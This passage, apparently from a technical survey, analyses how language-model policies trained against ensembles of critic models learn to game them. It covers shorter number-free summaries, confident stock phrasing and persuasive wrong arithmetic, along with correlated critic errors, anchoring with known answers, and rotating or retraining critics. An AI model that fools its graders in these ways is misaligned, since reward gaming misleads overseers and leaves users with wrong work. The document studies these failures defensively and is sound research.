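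The news summaries became shorter and no longer contained numbers. A short summary without numbers makes few claims that could contradict the article, so every critic trained to detect contradictions rewarded it. On this task the ensembles did little better than single critics, and using members from different pretraining runs made almost no difference.

### Why critics agree far from their training data

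An uncertainty penalty helps with unfamiliar inputs only if the critics disagree about them. Ensembles of neural networks tend to disagree most near the boundary between good and bad examples, and they can all agree even on inputs unlike anything in their training data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves toward outputs where all the critics extrapolate in the same wrong way.

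In an invented example, two critics judge replies by how thorough they look, measured by t, and all the labeled replies have t between 0 and 1. Critic A gives a probability of σ(2t) that a reply is good, and critic B gives σ(2(t − 1)). At t = 0.5 the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, so the critics clearly disagree. At t = 5, far outside the labeled range, both probabilities exceed 0.999, even though a reply that elaborate might be useless. The variance falls from 0.05 to practically zero, so subtracting it from the mean pushes the policy further toward t = 5.

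Another of their measurements seems to conflict with this, but it came from a policy trained on a single critic. As that policy learned to summarize Reddit posts, the critics' rankings of its outputs agreed less and less, especially under a weak KL penalty. The policy moved toward outputs that its critic overrated, which the other critics did not necessarily overrate. A policy trained on all the critics loses reward when it exploits only one of them, so it is left to exploit the errors they share. Averaging the critics' scores does not reduce those errors, and Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone cannot reveal them.

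Coste and colleagues had been more optimistic because an ensemble with a small KL penalty eliminated overoptimization in their experiments. One reason for the difference is that the gold model that labeled their training data also graded the policy, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and an evaluator that was not trained on them. Another is that Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each penalty, which gave it more time to find an exploit, while Coste and colleagues recorded reward and KL divergence as a run progressed. Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for specific habits in the outputs, which an average score can hide.

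### Four critics on grade-school mathematics

Unlike summaries, grade-school math problems have an answer key, so accuracy can be checked without relying on another model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) used a method they call RLME to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on GSM8K, and used the known answers only to track its accuracy. The critic's prompt contains the problem, the solution and the final answer, followed by the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the critic's next word is "yes."

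In the first experiment, the current policy served as its own critic. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, and over six runs it stayed close to that of a policy rewarded for matching the known answers. When the researchers kept training far beyond the point where accuracy leveled off, the reward continued to rise but accuracy collapsed.

The policy had learned to sound certain by repeating its final answer and inserting phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer." In one problem, a customer has ordered $15 worth of food and needs to spend $18 to get free delivery, so the correct answer is 3. The policy answered 12 before doing any work, gave the order total as $18, and then wrote 18 − 18 + 12 = 12. Rentschler and Roberts attribute the success of such solutions to acquiescence bias, a tendency to answer yes regardless of the question.

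To see whether more critics would help, the researchers averaged the log-probabilities from four: the current policy and frozen copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo-Base, which come from three other developers. The reward rose more smoothly than with one critic, but accuracy again improved at first and then collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising. The policy had again settled on stock phrasing, and most of the critics gave it high scores.

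Averaging the critics' log-probabilities penalizes a single low score more than averaging their probabilities does, which makes the collapse stronger evidence that the policy found errors every critic misses. If three critics give a solution a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average log-probability is −1.16, which is worse than the −0.69 it would get if all four gave it 0.5. The policy therefore gains little from an exploit that works on only some of the critics.

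The result may not generalize beyond this experiment. One of the four critics was the policy, so training changed that critic along with the solutions it judged. In a shorter comparison with a single critic, however, it made little difference whether the critic was the current policy or a frozen copy. All the critics were small, had no training as critics, and judged whole solutions instead of steps. The published objective also has no KL penalty, and a penalty could have delayed the collapse.

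### Anchoring the reward with a few known answers

Rentschler and Roberts found a remedy: they included the correct answer in the critic's prompt for a fraction of the training problems, so that the critic only had to compare two numbers. Accuracy remained stable throughout extended training when 10% of prompts included the answer, and declined slightly when 1% did. They appear to have tested this only with the policy as its own critic, and they did not combine it with the four-critic ensemble.

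So few answers are enough because a logarithmic reward penalizes confident rejection severely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a critic gives a correct solution a probability of 0.90 and a persuasive wrong one 0.99. On an ordinary problem, the wrong solution earns log(0.99/0.90), or 0.095, more. On an anchored problem, the critic gives the correct solution 0.99 and the wrong one 0.01, so the wrong one earns log(0.99/0.01), or 4.6, less. The policy can't see the critic's prompt, so it has to use the same approach on both. Persuasion therefore lowers the average reward once more than about 2% of problems are anchored. At 10% the loss is clear, while at 1% persuasion still raises the average reward, but only about half as much as it would without anchoring. If the reward were the probability itself instead of its logarithm, the threshold would be about 8%.

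These thresholds shift with the assumed probabilities, so their fit with the experiment is only suggestive. Cheng and colleagues' step-level experiments provide similar evidence, since known answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable. But anchoring requires some problems that have known answers and resemble the rest. A policy that could recognize the anchored problems could solve them properly and exploit the critic on all the others.

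### Requiring every critic to accept

The remaining possibility is that Rentschler and Roberts combined the scores too leniently. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tried the strictest rule on GSM8K, which counts a solution as good only if all three critics, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, accept it. Zhou trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, for two rounds on pairs of its own solutions, one accepted and one rejected, to make the accepted one more probable.

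Before training, all three critics accepted 41% of the policy's wrong answers. After training, all three accepted 73%, on average over three runs, and the policy's accuracy had not changed. A larger Qwen model that had supplied no reward also accepted wrong answers more often than before, so the policy had not merely learned to exploit weaknesses specific to its three critics.

Zhou also trained a policy on a single critic, Qwen3-4B itself, and then had all three critics judge its answers. On 255 problems, all three accepted a wrong answer after training but had not all accepted the policy's earlier answer. On 117 of these, no critic had accepted the earlier answer. The new wrong answers were shorter on average than the earlier ones and tidily structured, but their arithmetic was wrong, so format rules would not catch them.

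One feature of the setup inflated the problem. Zhou had the policy answer in a format that suppresses reasoning, which held its accuracy near 20%. If a is the policy's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the critic accepts and m the share of correct answers that it rejects, then the critic's acceptance rate exceeds the accuracy by

(1 − a)f − am,

which can't be more than 1 − a. A policy that is right 20% of the time leaves room for an 80-point gap, and one that is right 90% of the time leaves room for only 10. When Zhou let policies reason at length, their accuracy started between 76% and 88%, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. But the limit depends on accuracy staying where it is. In the experiments of Rentschler and Roberts, the policy passed 90% and then lost its accuracy in longer training, which reopened the gap.

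Zhou attributes the shared blind spot to the critics reading the proposed solution first and judging whether it looks right. The Qwen critic still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when told to recompute the answer, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. In another experiment, the reward came from a critic that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. That critic accepted none of about 380 wrong answers during training. This method works only when the critic can solve the problem (this one solved 93%) and when two answers are easy to compare. It offers no obvious way to judge the individual steps of a proof.

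### The worked example with two critics

The invented example shows why a second critic can remove most errors and still leave the policy on course for failure. The earlier version of critic B caught nearly all the errors that only critic A misses, but this one is less reliable and catches half:

| Kind of solution | Share at the start | Critic A accepts | Critic B accepts | Average | Both accept |
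|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Visibly wrong | 37.9% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Wrong in a way only A misses | 2% | 99% | 50% | 74.5% | 49.5% |
| Wrong in a way every critic misses | 0.1% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% |

The last column assumes that the two critics judge independently within each kind. The next table applies the same round-by-round update as before. Each cell gives the share of correct solutions, followed by the share of errors that every critic misses:

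| After round | A alone | A and B averaged | Both must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.8% / 0.2% | 97.4% / 0.2% | 98.5% / 0.2% |
| 10 | 91.7% / 0.4% | 99.1% / 0.4% | 98.9% / 1.1% |
| 20 | 80.9% / 0.9% | 98.8% / 1.1% | 93.0% / 7.0% |
| 36 | 48.0% / 2.5% | 95.1% / 4.9% | 38.6% / 61.4% |
| 60 | 8.6% / 4.4% | 66.3% / 33.7% | 0.6% / 99.4% |

Averaging eliminates the errors in A's private blind spot, even though B catches only half of them, because their average acceptance rate, 74.5%, is lower than the 90% for correct solutions. Accuracy peaks at 99.1% in round 13, compared with 95.8% in round 2 for critic A alone. But the second critic does not slow the growth of the shared errors, which outnumber correct solutions in round 68, just as they did with the more reliable critic B.

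If both critics must accept a solution, accuracy peaks slightly higher, at 99.3%, but as early as round 6. Because rejections of correct solutions compound, the policy is less accurate from round 32 on than it would have been with critic A alone, and shared errors again take over in round 34.

The crossing comes at round 34, half of 68, because the critics have identical acceptance rates on these two kinds of solution. Passing both independently is therefore equivalent to passing one critic twice, and each round under the strict rule has the same effect as two rounds with a single critic. A developer who adopts the strict rule therefore needs to stop sooner or strengthen the KL penalty. If the critics' verdicts on these two kinds of solution always coincided, the strict rule would accept them at the same rates as a single critic, and the crossing would return to round 68.

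### When critics wrongly reject the same answers

Real critics do tend to reject the same correct answers, but this overlap has a drawback that the example leaves out. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know." The task tests recall rather than reasoning. An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Policies trained with lenient critics learned to answer everything, so the researchers also tested strict critics, which accepted only 35% of the answers the policy gave before training.

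The strict critics tended to reject answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The policy correctly answered twelve such questions among the 750 used in training, and one critic rejected eleven of those answers. After training on that critic, a Llama policy refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had named correctly before, none of which had been in the training questions. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know," the policy still gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

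A majority vote of five critics did not help, because the critics tended to reject the same answers. The vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the two policies trained on it refused to give 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they could previously name. Accuracy and the overall refusal rate did not show that the loss was mainly in one category. In a reasoning task, a policy might similarly abandon a valid but unusual method of proof because all the critics mark it down, but nobody has tested this yet.

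The worked example can't show this, because it treats all correct solutions as one kind with one acceptance rate. Its other simplifications also affect when the crossing happens. In the example, the policy can't get better at solving problems, but such improvement would delay the crossing. Rentschler and Roberts's policy tripled its accuracy before it began to fail. The example also keeps acceptance rates fixed. In one of Zhou's experiments, the share of wrong answers accepted by an unchanged critic rose from 65% to 89%, while the number of wrong answers barely changed. The policy was making its errors more convincing, which would make the crossing happen earlier.

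The example also assumes that the policy can repeat a successful error on any problem. Yue and Vance found that this depends on the error. When a critic rewarded a particular wrong answer, the policy memorized it for that question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. When a critic rewarded long answers, the policy wrote long answers everywhere. Lists, padded summaries and declarations of certainty are also habits that carry over to new questions.

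Chance also affects whether training reinforces an error. A kind of error that makes up 0.1% of solutions appears in only 1.6% of groups of 16, so a short run on few problems may never reinforce it, while a run that samples a million solutions will contain it about a thousand times. The rounds in the example don't correspond to any number of training steps, so 68 and 34 can be used to compare the two rules but not to predict when a real policy will fail.

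## How much an additional critic adds when errors are correlated

The worked example sorted errors into those that one critic misses and those that every critic misses. Real critics' errors partly overlap, so when one critic overrates a solution, the others are more likely than usual to overrate it too. The correlation between their errors, ρ, measures how strong this tendency is. It is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they always move together.

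Let a critic's error be the amount by which its score exceeds the solution's true quality. Suppose that J critics have errors with mean zero, equal variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors contains J variances, each equal to σ², and J(J − 1) covariances, which average ρσ². Taking the mean divides the sum by J and its variance by J², so the variance of the average error is

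[Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] / J² = σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

For independent critics this would be σ²/J. The effective number of critics is the number of independent critics whose average error would have the same variance:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

For any positive ρ, the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, however many critics a developer adds:

| Correlation | 2 critics | 4 critics | 8 critics | Upper limit |
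|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.50 | 3.33 | 5.00 |
| 0.4 | 1.43 | 1.82 | 2.11 | 2.50 |
| 0.65 | 1.21 | 1.36 | 1.44 | 1.54 |

At a correlation of 0.65, four critics are equivalent to 1.36 independent ones, and adding a fifth raises that only to 1.39. Replacing the original four with four whose correlation is 0.4 would raise it from 1.36 to 1.82, more than any number of critics could reach at 0.65.

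The formula assumes equally accurate critics, and adding a less accurate one can increase the error. Suppose a second critic's typical error is s times as large as the first's, and their errors have correlation ρ. Averaging the two gives a lower error variance than the first alone only if s² + 2ρs < 3. With independent errors, s can be as high as 1.73. At a correlation of 0.65 the limit is 1.2, so a second critic whose errors are a quarter larger makes the plain average worse than the first critic alone.

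### What disagreement can and cannot reveal

Afrin and Shihab split each critic's error into a shared part c, which is the same for every critic, and an individual part u. If these parts are independent of each other and constant offsets between critics have been removed, then

- variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,
- expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J,

where disagreement is the variance of the critics' scores for a single solution. The shared part does not appear in the second formula. For four critics with a correlation of 0.65, disagreement captures 26% of σ², and the other 74% remains in the average.

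Low disagreement can mean that the critics are accurate or that they are all wrong in the same way. High disagreement can also occur when the average is reliable. For eight critics with independent errors, the expected variance among their scores is 0.875σ², but the variance of their average error is only 0.125σ². An uncertainty penalty would lower the reward here even though the average is fairly reliable.

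A more elaborate statistic computed from the scores would not detect an error that every critic shares. Suppose every critic scores a padded solution two points higher than a concise one. The padded solution may be two points better, or the two may be equally good and every critic may overrate padding by two points. The scores are the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that adding any function of the solution that averages zero to the true quality, and subtracting it from every critic's error, leaves all the scores unchanged, along with their averages, variances and correlations. Detecting the shared error takes outside information, such as known answers, or an assumption about how the errors arise.

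### How the risk grows with the amount of search

The variance describes the error on a typical solution, but best-of-K sampling favors solutions whose scores are too high. Afrin and Shihab therefore bounded the overstatement, which is the amount by which the ensemble's average score for the chosen solution exceeds its true quality. They assumed that the average error has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. (If the errors are normal, v is the variance derived above.) For any positive number t, the largest of K average errors then has an expected value of at most

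(1/t) × log(K × exp(t²v/2)) = (log K)/t + tv/2.

This holds because the exponential of t times the largest error can't exceed the sum of all K exponentials, each of which has an expected value of at most exp(t²v/2). The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log K / v), which gives

expected overstatement ≤ b + √(2v log K).

Here b is the critics' average constant offset for the problem. It is the same for every solution to that problem, so it doesn't affect which one wins.

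For K = 32, the second term is 2.63σ with one critic, 2.26σ with four critics whose correlation is 0.65, and 1.32σ with four independent critics. The difference is larger when measured by how many solutions each ensemble can choose among before its bound reaches that of one critic choosing among 32. That number is 32 raised to the power J_eff, which is about 110 for the four correlated critics and about a million for four independent critics.

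The loss of quality compared with the best solution in the sample has a bound of 2√(2v log K). Both bounds are loose. In simulations with normal errors, covering 120 combinations of J, ρ and K with 50,000 problems each, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its bound. The bounds are more useful for comparing ensembles than for predicting how much damage a search will do.

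The assumption about tails is a more serious limit because a blind spot can violate it. Suppose one solution in 1,000 contains an error that makes every critic overrate it by 10σ, and that the average error is otherwise normal with variance σ². The rare error raises the variance only to about 1.1σ², and an estimate from ordinary solutions can miss even that increase. With a variance of 1.1σ², the formula gives 3.9σ for K = 1,000. But a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing the rare solution, which would nearly always be selected, so the expected overstatement is above 6σ.

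Afrin and Shihab also extended the bound to a search that uses earlier scores to choose what to try next. The extended bound holds if each new solution's average error still has an expected value of zero and equally light tails, given everything that came before. Reinforcement learning can break this condition because it moves the policy toward solutions that the critics overrate. The bound is therefore not guaranteed to hold for a policy that adapts to its critics during training.

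### An audit on grade-school mathematics

Afrin and Shihab tested all 31 ensembles that can be formed from five critics. They used 320 GSM8K problems and reserved 120 of them for the final comparison. SmolLM2-360M, a very small language model, wrote 32 solutions to each problem. The researchers compared the plain mean with the best single critic, the minimum and the uncertainty-weighted rule. They also tried CARE, a published method that models hidden factors influencing several critics at once, and weights chosen to minimize correlated error.

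At least one of the 32 solutions was correct on 44 of the 120 problems. With all five critics, the plain mean chose a correct solution on 12 problems. The minimum, the uncertainty-weighted rule and the covariance-based weights each did so on 13, CARE on 11, and the best single critic on 9. None of these differences from the plain mean was statistically significant.

Using more critics helped a little. Taking the mean of all five raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points over the average single critic (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and clearly reduced overstatement.

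These results provide little evidence about strong policies. Only 3% of SmolLM2's solutions were correct, so each comparison depends on a handful of problems. The audit also used solutions fixed in advance, so no policy had trained against the critics.

The researchers hoped to use known answers on 80 reserved problems to certify a limit on overstatement without assuming that errors were normally distributed. The certified limits were valid but useless, because each equaled the largest error that the score range permitted. This happened because the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the median estimated variance was only 0.017. The researchers estimate that a useful certificate would take about 100,000 pairs of solutions.

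An earlier audit by the same researchers drew its ensembles from five reward models and tested them on solutions from two small policies. An ensemble of four had an effective number of about 1.5. Going from one critic to four reduced how much the score overstated quality by a third for one policy and almost half for the other, but it reduced the loss of quality in the selected solutions by only 10% and 16%. The effective number may be too low because the audit measured quality with another reward model, and noise in that measure looks like an error shared by all four critics.

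### Nine judges, two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) directly measures the effect of correlated errors in a panel of LLM judges. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The main task was natural language inference, in which a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and a judge's answer counted as an error if it differed from the most common human label.

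On the first dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. That makes nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones and puts the ceiling for any number of similar judges at about 2.6. Five judges already provide 1.96. Kohli also simulated a panel whose members had the same individual error rates but voted independently, allowing for differences in the difficulty of the items:

| Task | Effective number | Majority vote | Best single judge | Vote if independent |
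|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Language inference (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better response (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel never did meaningfully better than its best member. On MNLI, removing any one of six judges raised the panel's accuracy, which is consistent with the formula for a less accurate second critic. When all nine judges gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.46. The best stable method of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to the independent panel.

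Some of the correlation may come from ambiguous sentences, where the human majority is only one defensible answer. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the effective number was still just 2.67. How well the result carries over to reasoning is less clear, because none of the tasks required judging the steps of a proof and nobody had optimized the items to fool the judges. Training can also make a panel's errors overlap more, as it did in Zhou's experiment, so an effective number measured before training may overstate the protection that remains afterward.

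The effective number of judges depends heavily on which judges a developer chooses. Kohli's nine judges had a correlation of 0.44 on RewardBench. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 for ten judges on the same benchmark, which makes them worth 3.5 independent judges. The paper's largest panel, with 16 judges from five families, was worth about 4.7.

### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

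The effective number uses only correlations between pairs of critics, which do not determine how often all the critics fail together. Suppose that each of three critics accepts half of all wrong solutions, and that any two of them both accept a quarter. Every pairwise correlation is then zero, and the effective number is 3. If the critics are fully independent, all three accept 12.5% of wrong solutions. But the same individual and pairwise rates could also occur if all three accept one quarter of wrong solutions and a different single critic accepts each remaining quarter, in which case 25% pass all three. The rates can also occur if all three reject one quarter and a different pair accepts each remaining quarter, in which case none pass all three.

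*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proved that this ambiguity exists for any group of three or more models and measured its size. The study covered 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from 21 providers. All 67 gave a wrong answer on 5.2% of 330 problems from MATH-500, while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. A simpler version, fitted to the average correlation, was accurate for pairs of models but increasingly underestimated joint failure as the group grew.

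The 5.2% is only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail. Chen found a similar pattern in competitive programming, where all 18 models tested failed on 5 of 63 problems. The models never all failed on the same multiple-choice science question, but they all failed on 10 of 79 when they had to answer the same questions without options. These models were solving problems rather than judging solutions. A critic's yes-or-no verdict can be right by chance, like a multiple-choice answer, so the rates for critics could be quite different.

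*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) derives how much correlated errors weaken a group of critics that must all accept a solution. Suppose half of the solutions are correct, critics never reject a correct one, and each critic accepts 30% of the wrong ones on average. If the critics were independent, 99.8% of the solutions that passed five of them would be correct. With a correlation of 0.3 between their verdicts on wrong solutions, 95.3% would be correct, so the error rate among accepted solutions would be about 20 times as high. The first critic removes 70% of the wrong solutions, but the fifth removes only about 26% of those that reach it, because the errors that survive the early critics are the persuasive ones.

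If every critic accepts a fraction m of the wrong solutions, the share of correct solutions among those that pass can't exceed

p / (p + (1 − p)m),

where p is the share that was correct at the start. With p = 0.5 and m = 0.05, the limit is 95.2% for any number of critics. Han tested the theory only on synthetic data and did not include a policy that learns. In the worked example, training increases the share of shared errors before the critics see the next batch, so p itself falls and takes the limit down with it.

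Dependence among a single critic's errors can also matter. GRPO compares a group of solutions to the same problem, and *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports substantial dependence among one critic's errors within a group. It argues that adding critics to a majority vote would not address this dependence. However, its data could not separate correlated mistakes from differences in problem difficulty.

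### Overlap among step-level critics

No published study appears to have measured how much the errors of different step-level critics overlap. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) provides indirect evidence by testing critics on solutions that reach a correct answer through flawed reasoning. Apart from the two critics released with the paper, every openly available critic tested caught fewer than half of these solutions.

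Two critics that each miss more than half of the solutions must miss some of the same ones. If each misses 60%, both miss at least 20%. They would both miss 36% if their errors were independent, and up to 60% if their errors coincided. With three critics that each miss 60%, the miss rates alone don't guarantee that any solution is missed by all three, so the overlap would need to be measured directly.

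*Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) found that some step-level critics lean strongly toward positive scores and others toward negative ones, and that critics perform unevenly across types of reasoning. But critics can differ in leniency without catching different errors. A strict critic may reject everything that a lenient one rejects, along with many correct steps.

### Which differences between critics help

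Changing the random seed in fine-tuning is the cheapest way to create another critic, but the new critic shares most of the original's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found that critics from separate pretraining runs helped more, though they all learned from the same labels and still shared some biases. New labels from different annotators might remove these biases. Comparing commercial models can't isolate the effect of training data, because models from different companies also differ in architecture and training method.

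*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On the leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

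Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they shared a company or an architecture, and also when they were more accurate. On the smaller leaderboard, pairs from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs. An increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added about 5.5 points. Developers who replace weak critics with strong ones may therefore get fewer errors in total but more overlap among those that remain.

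*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a measure of agreement that corrects for accuracy. It takes the amount by which two models agree more than independent models with the same accuracies would, and divides that by the largest amount possible. Across 130 models, those with higher accuracy made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Preliminary results for Mamba, a non-transformer architecture, suggested that changing the architecture might not be enough to make mistakes less similar.

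A critic can also be too similar to the policy. Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade free-text answers from other models, and each judge gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like its own, even after adjustment for accuracy. Kim and colleagues pointed out that when a judge's own answers serve as the answer key, a wrong answer counts as correct whenever the judge made the same mistake. A developer who selects critics only for their differences from each other could therefore still leave the policy's most common errors undetected.

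Choosing critics from different families helps only slightly on ordinary items. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.44 for judges from the same family and 0.39 for judges from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number to 1.93. In Chen's main comparison of 15 models, correlations were also only slightly higher within families than between them.

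Model families can differ much more when someone is trying to fool them. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, answers that were just a single symbol or a stock opening phrase raised the average false-acceptance rate to 81% for Llama-3-70B and 67% for Qwen2.5-72B, but to only 15% for GPT-4o. A panel that includes a resistant critic would block many of these exploits under the minimum rule. This benefit may not last through training, since Rentschler and Roberts's policy learned phrasing that most of its critics accepted, even though the critics came from several developers.

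*Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a system that submitted its attempts to solve an open mathematical problem to two verifiers, one based on GPT and one on Gemini. In three of twelve cases, the Gemini verifier approved an attempt that the GPT verifier rejected, so a system relying on Gemini alone would have announced a solution three times. The GPT verifier approved nothing, so it would have blocked all three by itself. The second model family was still useful because the developers could not know beforehand which verifier would be too lenient.

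A critic that works by a different mechanism offers a clearer advantage. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a strict symbolic checker with an 8-billion-parameter LLM judge on 400 mathematical responses. The checker accepted no wrong answers. In every disagreement, the judge accepted a response that the checker rejected, sometimes by giving credit for unfinished work. The checker typically erred by rejecting correct responses, while the judge erred by accepting wrong ones.

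Confident phrasing and tidy formatting can sway the judge but don't affect such a checker. But like the checker in HERO, it needs known answers and can't detect a faulty step that leads to a correct answer, so the learned critics have to catch those steps.

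## Swapping and retraining critics during training

An ensemble scores every solution with every critic. A developer can instead use one critic at a time and change it during training, so the policy has less time to exploit each one. Rotating among existing critics adds no new information, but retraining a critic on labeled outputs from the current policy can remove a blind spot, even one shared by all the critics, if the labels reveal it.

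### Rotation approximates the mean

Suppose a developer has k critics and draws one at random to score each batch of solutions. The policy gradient is the direction in which the training algorithm shifts the policy's parameters. With critic i, it is

gᵢ = E[rᵢ(y) ∇ log π(y)],

where E is the average over solutions y that the policy π writes, rᵢ(y) is the critic's score, and ∇ log π(y) is the direction that makes y more probable. The score appears only as a multiplier, so averaging over the random choice of critic gives

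(g₁ + … + g_k)/k = E[r̄(y) ∇ log π(y)].

This is the policy gradient for the mean score r̄. So an update under rotation is, in expectation, the same as one under the mean rule. A KL penalty doesn't change this, because the penalty is the same whichever critic is active.

However, individual updates are noisier. Their variance is the usual sampling variance plus the variance of g₁ to g_k around their mean. Larger batches reduce only the sampling variance, because one critic scores the whole batch. Drawing a critic separately for each problem lets larger batches reduce both. Drawing one for each solution would be a mistake under GRPO, which compares solutions to the same problem. If two critics' scores differed by an arbitrary constant, that constant would look like a difference in quality between the solutions.

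The equality also requires the algorithm to use the scores linearly. Subtracting the average score of the other solutions to the same problem is linear. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME, a method that trains a critic alongside the policy, does this without dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which breaks the equality. Suppose critic A gives two solutions 0.91 and 0.90, and critic B gives them 0.10 and 0.90:

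| | Solution 1 | Solution 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the mean score | −0.71 | +0.71 |
| GRPO when A is active | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| GRPO when B is active | −0.71 | +0.71 |
| Average under rotation | 0 | 0 |

The mean rule clearly favors the second solution. Under rotation with GRPO, A's preference of 0.01 cancels B's preference of 0.80, so the policy learns nothing on average. This behaves like GDPO, which normalizes each critic's scores before adding them. Even without this normalization, rotation only approximates the mean rule, because PPO's clipping and many optimizers also respond nonlinearly to the size of the reward.

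Rotation can't reproduce the minimum or an uncertainty penalty, since both need at least two scores for the same solution. Under rotation, the earlier solution that exploits one of five critics scores 10 in a fifth of the batches and 0.5 in the rest. Its average is 2.4, the same as under the mean rule, so it still beats a sound solution that all five critics score at 2.

### How often to switch

The expected gradient equals that of the mean only if the developer switches often enough for the policy to change little between switches. The invented example with critics A and B shows what happens otherwise. Critic B catches half of the errors that only A misses. If the developer alternates the critics every round, two rounds multiply the ratio of these errors to correct solutions by

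(0.99/0.90) × (0.50/0.90) = 0.61,

so the errors die out. They would keep growing only if B accepted more than 82% of them. The next table gives the share of correct solutions under three schedules, each starting with A:

| After round | Switch every round | Switch every 20 rounds | Switch every 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.3% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| 20 | 98.9% | 80.9% | 80.9% |
| 30 | 97.2% | 97.1% | 62.1% |
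| 40 | 93.0% | 93.0% | 38.7% |
| 60 | 66.3% | 66.3% | 66.3% |

With 40-round phases, accepted errors outnumber correct solutions in round 36, before B has scored anything. B then removes A's private errors within a few rounds. But the shared errors grow equally fast whichever critic is active, so all three schedules reach the same accuracy, and the shared errors outnumber correct solutions in round 68, as they do under the mean rule. If A's first phase lasted 60 rounds, the switch would come too late, and the share of correct solutions would fall to 8.6% and recover only to about 46% before the shared errors pushed it down again.

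The example probably makes recovery look easier than it is. In it, correct solutions always keep some share of the total, so a better critic can make them common again. A real policy may stop producing them altogether, which leaves the new critic no correct solutions to reward.

As of October 2026, no published controlled experiment appears to have tested pure rotation. The closest evidence comes from *Checking the Checkers*, which reports experiments on arithmetic in which a checker wrongly accepted responses with a particular feature. When the feature was the word "python," the share of problems that the policy solved on the first attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the checker made its mistake only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. Alternating between two critics has a similar effect on an error that only one of them accepts, because the error is rewarded only half the time.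 But those experiments used a single checker that erred at random, so they do not show what would happen if the second critic were partly fooled too, or if each critic stayed in place for hundreds of training steps.

### Why retraining uses the current policy's outputs

Errors in a critic's blind spot may be too rare to show up in a sample labeled before training, but they become more common as the policy exploits them. In the invented example with critic A alone, 1,000 solutions from the initial policy contain about 20 errors that only A misses and one that every critic misses. After 20 rounds, 1,000 solutions contain about 182 of the first kind and 9 of the second. A developer who labels the later sample therefore has roughly nine times as many examples of each kind to train on, for the same amount of labeling.

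The most detailed study of this process is *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, in which Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated the whole cycle of labeling, critic training and policy training four times. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Each round went as follows:

1. The latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 general instructions.
2. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled the better response in each pair.
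3. The researchers combined the new labels with those from earlier rounds, or set the earlier ones aside, and trained a new critic from the same starting checkpoint as before.
4. They used either the new critic alone or a combination of all the critics so far as the reward.
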